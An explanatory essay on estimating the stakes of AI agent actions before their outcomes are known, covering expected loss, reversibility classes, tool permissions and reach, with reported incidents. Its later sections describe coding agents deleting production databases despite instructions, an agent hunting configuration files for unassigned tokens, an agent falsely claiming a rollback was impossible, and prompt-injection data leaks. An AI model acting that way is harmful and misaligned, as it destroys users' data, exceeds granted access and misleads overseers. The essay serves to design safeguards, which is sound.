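# Estimating the stakes of an AI action before its consequences are known

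## What are the stakes of an action, and why estimate them in advance?

The stakes of an action are how much would be lost if the action turned out to be wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and each use of a tool is a tool call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats these calls as the building blocks of what agents do, and a long task can contain hundreds of them. Agents now act faster than people can check, so someone has to decide which actions to review, usually before the results are visible.

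An AI agent might spend an afternoon making 300 tool calls on an online shop. Almost all of them correct text on product pages, a few change settings, and one schedules a script that will move the customer database to a new system. Everything goes live at midnight, and no results are visible yet. The one engineer still in the office has time to check ten of the calls.

She has to choose ex ante, before anyone knows the consequences. Choosing ex post, once they are known, would be easy but mostly pointless. A good outcome would also be weak evidence that the stakes were low. A migration with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the customer records will leave them intact 999 times in 1,000, and its stakes are equally high each time. Beforehand, she can see the text of the command, the account it runs under, any sum of money in it, and perhaps a list of the systems that read from the database.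 Each of these is a proxy, an observable stand-in for consequences she can't yet observe.

Checkers are in short supply. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs (proposed code changes) per developer rose 51% in a year. It attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents, and reports that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media authority (IMDA), describes continuous human oversight of every agent workflow as impractical at scale.

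### Error, stakes and expected loss

People who call an action "risky" may mean that it is likely to be wrong, or that it would be very bad if it were wrong. The probability of error answers to the first meaning and the stakes answer to the second. Expected loss combines them:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability of error} \times \text{average loss if wrong}$$

Here are two of the 300 calls, with invented figures.

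| Action | Probability of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the text of a product page | 10% | 50 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Migrate the customer database | 0.1% | 2,000,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |

An engineer who ranks actions only by probability of error will spend all ten checks on product pages, since a text correction is a hundred times as likely to be wrong as the migration. But the migration's expected loss is 400 times as large, so ranking by expected loss would put it first.

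The reversal holds even if the figures are far off. A text correction that was certain to be wrong would still cost only 50 dollars, a fortieth of the migration's expected loss. The migration's expected loss would match the text correction's 5 dollars only if its chance of error fell to 1 in 400,000. The error rate determines the ranking when two actions have similar stakes, but when their losses differ by several orders of magnitude, a rough estimate of the stakes can improve the ranking more than a refined estimate of the error rate.

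The value of a check is the loss it prevents minus its cost. The loss it prevents depends on the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the check lets through. If the engineer misses one error in five, reviewing the migration saves 1,600 dollars on average, while reviewing the text correction saves 4 dollars, which is probably less than her time costs. Migrations are hard to read, so she may well miss nine in ten of their errors, but reviewing this one would still save 200 dollars on average.

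Existing systems differ in which quantity they estimate. Meta's Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned model that Adams and colleagues describe, predicts how likely a diff is to cause a bad outcome, mainly an incident in a live system, but not how bad the incident would be. By contrast, Dayos, an enterprise automation company whose practice IMDA reports, scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step, but not on how likely a mistake was. The agent handled password resets and similar requests, which made up 60% of tickets, without an engineer in the loop. It was not allowed to handle production deployments and security changes, which were in the top 10%. This is a sensible starting point, but it can tie up scarce staff on work that almost never fails.

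The Singapore framework lists factors that affect impact separately from those that affect likelihood. Reversibility and access to sensitive data are on the impact list, and autonomy and task complexity are on the likelihood list. Access to external systems is rightly on both, because an agent that can send data out can do more damage, and one that reads untrusted web pages is more likely to pick up malicious instructions. A single "risk" number combining these factors wouldn't show whether impact or likelihood had changed.

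### Stakes as a range of losses

So far each action has had a single loss, but a real migration can fail in several ways. It can drop an hour of orders, scramble addresses that nobody looks at for a month, or destroy records whose backup turns out to be unusable. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The 2 million dollars in the table is an average over such a set, so it doesn't show how likely or how severe each scenario is.

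An average loss doesn't show how widely the possible losses vary, and that can change which action ranks as higher-stakes. Suppose that a payment and a change to access settings are equally likely to be wrong. A wrong payment always costs 10,000 dollars. A wrong access setting costs nothing in 99 cases out of 100, because nobody finds the opening, and 500,000 dollars in the hundredth. The average loss from a mistake is 10,000 dollars for the payment and 5,000 for the setting, so ranking by average loss puts the payment first for review. Ranking by worst case puts the setting first, because its largest possible loss is 50 times the payment's.

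Which ranking to use depends on who bears the loss. A large firm that makes thousands of such changes a year, and can absorb half a million dollars, does best by the average, since over many actions the average is roughly what it will pay. For a small firm the same loss might be the end of the business, and no run of cheap mistakes makes up for that. (The average is also hard to estimate when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total.)

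### The stakes of not acting

Checking takes time, and blocking or delaying an action can cause a loss of its own. Suppose the agent has prepared a patch for a security flaw in the shop's checkout page. There is a 2% chance that the patch breaks the page, which would cost 20,000 dollars, so the expected loss from applying it is 400 dollars. The engineer can review the patch tomorrow, but the flaw stays open until then, and there is, say, a 0.5% chance that an attacker uses it and does a million dollars of damage. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 5,000 dollars, while the review can save at most 400 dollars on average.

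An estimate that covers only the consequences of acting will wrongly make patching look like the riskier choice in this case. Anthropic scored agents' tool calls by what could happen if something went wrong, and deploying fixes and patches to live web applications was among the riskier groups. The score fairly reflects the harm a bad patch can do, but a policy that held back every action with such a score would make the shop less safe.

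Some evaluations of agents allow for this. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut recorded agent runs off at a critical moment and asked 20 models for the next step. Many of the scenarios come in pairs that share the same underlying goal, but only one of the two has a safe way to do what the user asked. The pairs therefore show when a model that refuses everything is refusing needlessly. The test doesn't measure how much harm a needless refusal does, which is the question in the patch example.

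The same issue arises with default settings. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor is reachable. This is clearly right for a payment, since most payments can wait until morning, but denying a patch against an ongoing attack could do more harm than any other option. Denial is a good default only when delay would do little harm, so someone has to estimate the harm of delay too.

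Reviewing one action also delays the actions queued behind it. If only ten checks are available, using one on a spelling correction leaves one fewer for the migration.

### What counts as one action

The 300 calls include about 290 text corrections. Each has an expected loss of 5 dollars, too little to merit a check on its own, but together they have an expected loss of 1,450 dollars, nearly as much as the migration's. The errors may also share a cause. If the agent has misread how the shop writes its prices, the same mistake will be on every page, and checking one correction will reveal it. So the engineer has good reason to use one of her ten checks on a text correction, as a sample of the whole batch.

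The score depends on what counts as one action, which is usually a single tool call, a sequence of calls, or a standing permission for calls of a certain kind.

Probability of error grows with the length of a sequence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows its method from bank credit risk and approximates expected harm as the product of three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its blast radius, the range of things it could harm. The probability covers the whole run. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is

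$$1-(1-h)^T$$

With a 0.1% chance of failure per step, the chance of at least one failure in 300 steps is about 26%. The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which is generous to agents. IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure early in a supply-chain task, which could lead later steps to order far too much or too little stock, even though each order would be reasonable if the figure were correct.

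A sequence of actions can also have higher stakes than any single step in it. Reading a confidential file does no damage, and neither does sending an email, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may have leaked it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes such actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous". One remedy is to let a tool call's rating depend on what came before it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) built a guard that does this. Once a session has read data, the guard assigns its most severe class to any call that can send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

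Judges who look for the worst single step tend to miss harm that escalates across a chain of actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a severity scale whose top level applies only to chains of harmful actions that get worse as they go. Three language models graded the few such chains in the test, and each time they gave the level that fitted the worst step alone. Judging a chain is even harder for someone who sees only isolated tool calls. Anthropic notes that its data on other companies' agents consist of such calls, and that it cannot reconstruct how they combine into longer sequences.

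The stakes of a standing permission are the easiest to underestimate, because granting one takes a single click. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can last permanently for a project. Adams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Meta for codemods, programs that apply one mechanical edit across a whole codebase. Reviewers vet the transformation once, and the diffs it produces then skip individual AI review. The stakes of such an approval are the combined stakes of every action it will allow. Permission for 10,000 text corrections, each with an expected loss of 5 dollars, has a total expected loss of 50,000 dollars, 25 times that of the migration.

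### The proxies

People can't tell in advance how much loss a tool call will cause, so in practice they score what they can see. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is involved. Shang and colleagues vary six properties of a scenario: how harmful the direct output is, how many people or things it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on the component, whether anyone can step in first, and whether the affected thing can return to its earlier state. The chance to step in differs from the other five because it mostly affects whether a mistake is stopped, rather than how much harm the mistake would do.

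The lists overlap a good deal, and most of what is on them comes down to five kinds of sign.

- Irreversibility: whether the person or agent that acted can restore the prior state with the means at hand. It leaves out size. Nobody can unsend a birthday greeting, and a mistake that allows compensation, such as a refund, can still do serious harm before the money arrives, as Waghmare and Sufi point out.
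- Blast radius and permissions: which systems, data and people the action could harm, and which access rights set the outer limit. This leaves out how much harm is likely inside the limit, and the right to call a tool is no evidence that anyone can undo a mistake made with it.
- Money: the sum that the action moves or commits. A transfer of a million dollars between a company's own accounts may put very little at risk, while a leaked medical record moves no money at all.
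- Dependents: how many other systems or people rely on the thing changed. A count leaves out how badly each would suffer, and it covers only the dependents that somebody has recorded.
- Contextual judgment: a model's estimate of the stakes after it has read the request and the surroundings. It can take in what the other four miss, such as the fact that the computer due for shutdown runs a monitor in an intensive care unit, but only if that fact is somewhere in the text the model receives.

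## Can the action be undone?

If an agent puts a wrong price on a product page, someone can correct it in the morning, but if it emails that price to 40,000 customers, nobody can take the email back. The email may not do more damage on the first day, but the shop has lost the chance to limit the damage once it discovers the mistake. Economists have a way to value that chance, which explains fairly precisely why irreversibility raises the stakes of an action.

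### What an undo is worth

The idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. In each of two periods, a landowner can preserve a tract of land or develop it, and development is permanent. The owner doesn't know at first which use will be more valuable, but will know by the second period. Waiting lets the owner choose either use with that knowledge, which developing immediately would prevent. Economists call the value of being able to choose after learning the "option value".

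Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Checking first always shows which it will be, but takes 1 off the result.

| Choice | Result if the action is right | Result if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no undo | +10 | −8 | 1 |
| Check first, and act only if it is right | +9 | −1 | 4 |
| Act now, with a free and complete undo | +10 | 0 | 5 |

Fisher's formula for the option value compares the average of the better outcomes with the better of the average outcomes:

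$$\text{option value} = E[\max\{B_0, B_1\}] - \max\{E[B_0], E[B_1]\}$$

Here $B_1$ is the later benefit of having acted, $B_0$ is the later benefit of having held off, and $E$ is the average over what might turn out to be true. In the example $B_0$ is always 0, while $B_1$ is 10 or −8. Someone who chooses after learning which it is gets 10 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 5, while someone who chooses beforehand averages 1 at best. The option value is therefore 4, and after paying 1 for the check the decision-maker is still 3 better off on average than by acting without it. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, so even a firm that cares only about its average result should pay for it.

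Irreversibility matters more when there is no time to check an action first. Without an undo, someone who can check first gets 4 instead of 5, while someone who must act at once gets 1 instead of 5. An agent that makes 300 calls before midnight must make most of them unchecked, because the engineer has time to check only ten.

An undo also has an advantage over a check, which is that nobody pays for it until something goes wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of error, $c$ the cost of a check and $u$ the cost of an undo. If both work perfectly, acting first and undoing any mistake is cheaper on average whenever

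$$p \times u < c$$

In the table, $p$ is one half, so an undo that costs less than 2 is better than a check that costs 1. The database migration has a 0.1% chance of error, so a perfect undo could cost nearly a thousand times as much as a perfect check and still be the better choice.

Real undos are worse than this, mainly because somebody has to notice the mistake first. Suppose the undo is free but the shop notices only a share $q$ of its mistakes in time to use it. Acting at once is worth $1 + 4q$ in the example, which beats checking first only if $q$ is above three quarters. If the migration scrambles addresses that nobody looks at for a month, and the shop deletes its backups after two weeks, having a backup on the night of the migration won't help.

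I think this changes the engineer's job: she doesn't have to choose ten calls to check and ignore the rest.

She can wait until morning to check the calls that she could easily and reliably undo, and use tonight's checks on those that nobody could reverse by then.

Option value also depends on learning something. If waiting brings no information, then in the example it lowers the payoff by 1 and leaves the same gamble, so the option to wait is worth 0. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A code review fits this assumption well enough, since the engineer can read the migration script without running it. But sometimes the engineer can only find out by trying, and then they will learn more from a small trial with a working undo than from a delay.

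Delay can have irreversible effects too. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of global warming. Waiting to control emissions avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but it also allows warming that can't be reversed. Leaving the checkout page unpatched is a small case of the same thing. The chapter also describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same may well be true for agents, since careful treatment of irreversibility won't correct an estimate of the loss that is wrong by a factor of 100.

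### What tools declare about themselves

The landowner knows that development is permanent. An agent's operator often doesn't know whether a tool call is, and the most readily available evidence is what the tool's own supplier declares. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, which run on programs called servers. The project's own post on the subject, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool:

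- Read-only: the tool doesn't change anything.
- Destructive: the tool may delete or overwrite things, where a non-destructive one only adds to them.
- Idempotent: a client can safely repeat the call with the same inputs.
- Open-world: the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites or email recipients.

By default, a client should assume that a tool with no hints can change things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they follow these defaults. Clients most often use hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one.

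None of the four hints covers reversibility. A tool that moves files to a trash folder could carry the same destructive hint as one that wipes them from the disk, although a user can easily recover files from the trash. Sending an email could count as non-destructive because it only adds something, but nobody can unsend it.

The hints may also be false. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, which is why Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from servers they don't trust. Hints also don't restrict what a tool can do, so an operator who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out has to block its network access.

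### Sorting tools by how recovery would work

Waghmare and Sufi built their Reversibility Classes to record what the hints leave out. The scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples below are from their registry of rated tools.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act | Run a read-only database query |
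| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact prior state | Act, then notify someone | Save a commit in Git, a version-control system |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Clear the list of changes prepared for a Git commit |
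| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Never act without authorisation | Run a query that changes a database |

An action belongs in R1 only if the full prior state is on record, whoever took the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that records every old value meets the first requirement, but the agent may still lack permission to restore those values, and a customer may already have read the new ones.

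Compensation, such as a refund, belongs in R2. This class requires a limited, knowable cost and agreement on what difference is acceptable, and a refund button alone doesn't establish either.

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers and rates 333 of them R0, meaning they change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, more than half (115) are R4, and the other 88 are spread across the three classes between. Agents use some tools far more than others, so the share of tools rated R4 can't be read as the share of actions that are irreversible, which Anthropic put at 0.8% in its own data. The registry is also deliberately cautious. It usually rates a tool by its broadest effect, with narrower rules for safer inputs, and it rates any call it doesn't recognise R4.

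Waghmare and Sufi then translated the MCP hints into their classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. Read-only tools became R0 and open-world tools became R4. Tools confined to a closed system became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was more severe for 85 of these and milder for 33. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry came out as R0, "no effect". No combination of hints produces R2, because the hints cannot express compensation.

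Many of these differences wouldn't change what an agent may do, since a policy that requires approval for R3 actions also requires it for R4. But for 61 tools, the difference did change whether approval was required. Following the hints would have meant requesting approval for 41 tools that don't need it according to the registry, and calling 20 without the approval that the registry requires.

The registry's labels are drafts, so the 118 differences don't show that the hints are wrong. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools with help from an AI system, mostly by approving its proposed ratings in batches. He rated 148, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry. Almost all the others were more severe. The ratings matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, the two ends of the scale, but for only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. The review confirmed the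 label for only one of the 31 tools that the registry calls exactly restorable.

That last figure is the most worrying in the paper, since R1 is the class in which an agent may change something first and tell people later. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count incidental notifications, such as an automatic message telling colleagues that a file has changed. The registry ignores them, but a reviewer who counts them will find that an outsider has nearly always seen something. The sample also contains every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, so it overstates how often the reviewer and the registry would disagree across all 536 tools. Still, one assisted reviewer who is also a coauthor is weak support for the labels, and that support comes mainly from the easy cases.

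### A test on recorded attacks

The Model Context Protocol post uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, sees untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content may then get the agent to leak the data. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard is meant for this situation. It restricts outgoing calls more tightly once an agent has read data.

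Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in an agent's data, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. Attackers had achieved their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could tie the success to a particular action. The guard would have requested approval at that action in all 29 cases. A simpler rule, which requests approval before any call that changes something, would have done so in 18.

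All 11 extra cases come from a simulated Slack workspace and depend on how one classifies web browsing. Fetching a page looks like reading, but an agent can leak data by putting the data in the address it requests. If fetching counts as an ordinary read, the guard also catches only 18. The comparison is therefore good evidence that apparently harmless reads deserve attention, but much weaker evidence that the guard would stop attacks in general.

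The guard covered more than the simpler rule but would have made only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 versus 1,895). Both totals are high, though. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Much of the useful work in customer service consists of changes that somebody might regret, so a policy that requires approval for all of them gives the reviewer a long queue and no indication of which changes could cause large losses.

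### Scoring the way back

Older work treated reversibility as something to compute or learn. In classical planning research, an action counts as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state, according to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, researchers trained agents to recognise states from which they couldn't reliably return. Relative reachability, a method by Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. SagaLLM applies compensating transactions, an idea from databases, to language-model agents. It plans a compensating action for each step in a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails.

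Before the agent acts, POLAR searches for a way to undo the action. Someone who knows the domain writes a catalogue of how each tool's effects relate to other tools, using five kinds of relation. Each entry has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that represents its author's confidence in it.

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | $w$ |
| The effect reverses itself while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
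| Another tool compensates for the effect, at a loss | $w \times (1 - \text{loss})$ |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect on an outside party | 0 |

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches the catalogue for a sequence of steps that would undo it, given the current state of the database. The sequence's score is the score of its weakest step. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

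Suppose an agent wants to change a flight booking, and the catalogue lists a way to change it back with a weight of 0.95 and a 10% loss. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so POLAR allows the call. With a 20% loss, the score would be 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR would block it.

The score has some odd properties as a measure of stakes. It multiplies confidence in the catalogue by the share of value recovered, so 0.855 could describe a certain loss of 14.5% or a free undo that the author only mostly trusts. It also contains no amounts. A 10% loss scores the same on a 100-dollar ticket as on a 100,000-dollar charter. And because only the weakest step counts, an undo with five steps that each lose 10% scores no worse than an undo with one. (POLAR does add up the losses, but it uses the total only to choose among sequences that have already passed.)

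Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench with six models in three settings: an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward, which reflects whether the agent did the customer's task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models did worse with POLAR. At the shop, only one model improved, and gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls that POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which many customers contact a shop to arrange.

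Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding undo sequences. In one variant, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, and the airline catalogue contains none, so the system refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087 with that variant and by 0.080 with the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent that often makes the wrong change may do better by making none. The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

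### What is left after an undo

Both systems rely on someone's claim that a particular undo works. Waghmare and Sufi checked some of these claims by running the tools and found failures.

In the file tests, an agent edited a document and a colleague edited it afterwards. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A merge that removes only the agent's edit kept the colleague's text whenever the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

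Git had a similar problem because its usual command for undoing a commit removes the latest one. When a colleague committed after the agent, the command removed her commit and left the agent's in place. In the database tests, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the states before the action and after the undo would have passed.

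Undoing an action is itself an action with its own stakes, which tend to grow as other people build on the mistake. Undoing a commit is usually trivial a minute later, but after a week it may take an afternoon, and the engineer may have to ask several people what they have done since.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details that no tool label contains. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in ordinary text boxes was restored in Chromium and Firefox but lost in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. These are small tests on invented data, chosen to probe particular claims, so they show that an undo can fail but not how often.

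*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by their effect on the outside world and derives a reversibility ratio for a whole task, which it describes as "known before execution begins". This is useful for planning, but reversibility can change after an action is taken. For example, an agent's commit may be easy to undo only until a colleague builds on it, which counts against treating reversibility as a fixed property of a tool. The class assigned in advance is better understood as a forecast, because reversibility also depends on what other people do next and how soon anyone notices the mistake.

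Some losses remain even after a perfect restoration. If the agent publishes the customer list on a public page, the shop can delete the page, but anyone who has copied the list still has it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate every intended disclosure to outsiders R4, even if the sender can delete the message or has a backup.

An action can also do harm before anyone undoes it. Suppose the agent changes a setting that switches off the shop's checkout, and the shop loses 4,000 dollars an hour until someone notices three hours later. Switching the setting back takes a second and restores it exactly, but the shop is still 12,000 dollars poorer. *Revisable by Design* leaves elapsed time out of its model, on the grounds that it is a sunk cost and doesn't affect what to roll back. That is correct once the outage has happened, but an estimate of the stakes made beforehand depends mostly on how long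 the outage would last.

Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by putting all actions that affect availability in R3, and they acknowledge that the class then mixes two different things. This is a reasonable patch because it brings such actions to a person's attention. But an action that affects a checkout taking $4,000 an hour would get the same rating as one that affects a checkout taking $4 a week.

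## What can the action reach?

Reversibility classes don't measure the size of an action's consequences. People usually estimate that size by starting from the action's blast radius. According to *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), Anthropic's security team uses a quick version of this estimate, multiplying scope by severity. Scope can range from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an annoyance to a serious incident.

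Scope is the easier of the two to find out, because much of it is recorded. A computer system allows or refuses a change according to the agent's credentials, such as passwords, account roles and tokens (long passwords that programs use). Someone who knows the credentials can work out much of what the agent could harm before it proposes any action.

### From a token to the backups

The engineer at the online shop would start by listing every credential that the agent can use. For each one she lists the resources it can alter, and then whatever those resources can alter in turn. She repeats the last step until the list stops growing:

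$$R_0 = \{\text{resources that the credentials can alter}\}$$

$$R_{n+1} = R_n \cup \{y : \text{some } x \text{ in } R_n \text{ can alter } y\}$$

Suppose one of the 300 calls adds a web address for a spring sale. The agent makes the call with a token that a colleague created last year to manage the shop's web addresses. The figures are invented.

| Where the engineer looks | What she finds | Loss if it went wrong |
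|---|---|---|
| The call itself | One new web address | 200 dollars |
| Everything else the token can alter | All the shop's web addresses, and the storage volume that holds the customer database | 20,000 dollars, if she can restore the volume from last night's backup |
| What a change to the volume alters in turn | The backups, which the hosting company deletes along with the volume | 2,000,000 dollars |

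Each step multiplies the estimate by 100. The last step is easy to skip because the backups were the reason to think the shop could survive losing the volume. A way to undo an action only helps if the action can't destroy it too, so an estimate of reversibility depends on an estimate of reach.

The list of credentials is often too short, because an agent may also be able to use credentials that nobody gave it if they are in files it can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The engineer therefore has to list the credentials the agent could find as well as those she assigned to it.

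Other agents belong on the list too. Clinton's team had an agent that helped with security incidents. It could read logs, post in the company's Slack and draft documents, but it couldn't edit code. In November 2025 the team moved it to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, with no human there yet, used Slack to ask a second agent that could write code for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm came of it, but the first agent's reach had grown without any change to its permissions.

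The older model already had this reach but hadn't used it. Someone who followed the links from Slack to the second agent and from there to the code would have found it. But in a company where everyone uses the same chat system, following every link will eventually put nearly everything on the list, making it useless for comparing actions. A reasonable place to stop is wherever a person has to approve the next step, as long as that person reads what they approve.

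### What an action could reach and what it touches

Potential reach overstates the stakes of routine work done under broad permissions. If all 300 of the shop's calls run under one account that can delete the database, a spelling correction has the same potential reach as the migration, and the engineer can't use reach to choose her ten.

She could instead score each call by the resource that the command names. This separates the spelling correction from the migration, but it misses indirect effects. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports an example from September 2026, although the report rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. One job involved clearing out an old test copy, which contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. The clean-up followed the pointers and removed about 55,550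 files in under two minutes, when only about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted.

The command named a test folder, so a score based on that folder alone would have been close to zero. If the pointers had been followed before anything was deleted, the count would have been 55,550 files, and the developer could have seen that this was far too many. For a single call, it is therefore better to estimate the stakes by starting with the resource the command names and following the links from there, ignoring whatever else the credential would allow.

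Potential reach is still the right measure for deciding whether to issue a credential. The issuer doesn't know which calls an agent will make with it, so the stakes depend on everything the credential permits. Potential reach is also a sensible fallback when an agent is about to run a long script and nobody can tell what the script will access or change.

### Agents that destroyed live systems

In three widely reported cases, a coding agent destroyed live data or a live environment. The cases show what people had assumed about the agent's reach. They became news because something broke, so they can't show how often this happens.

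In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but according to Fortune (2025) the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was an instruction, so the agent could still change the database. Replit's chief executive wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, and the company then began to separate development and production databases automatically.

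The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried, and recovered the data.

The second case has two detailed accounts, one from each side. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments, and it kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and deleted the production database with a single call that took nine seconds.

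Crane had created that token to manage web domains and believed it could do little else. When he asked the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (A model's explanation of its past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but agents misjudge how much their actions will affect often enough that Anthropic treats such errors as a separate category.) In fact, the token could delete production volumes. The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest one Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings they couldn't see.

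In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the incident from Railway's side. The token had Railway's broadest level of access, which covered everything in the account. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. The stakes of the same deletion therefore depended on the route the agent took. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. It also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere, and eventually recovered the database.

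Crane complains that Railway's tokens have no restrictions on what they can do, while Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that PocketOS could have used. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, explains that a narrower token wouldn't necessarily have helped, because even a token for a single project can do anything within one environment. A token that can edit domain settings in production can therefore also delete production volumes. The narrower tokens restrict where someone can act but not which actions they can take there, so anyone who estimated a token's reach from the word "project" would still have got it wrong.

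In both cases people first underestimated the loss and then overestimated it. Lemkin heard that his data was gone for good, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover his. Although the data turned out to be recoverable, PocketOS's customers still lost that Saturday to rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Recovery also isn't guaranteed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a disputed Swedish case in which the backup system failed and the producers had to recut a whole season.

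The third case is a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes on its own, and the agent judged it best to delete and rebuild an environment. A system that customers use was down for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had to approve the change.

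Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.

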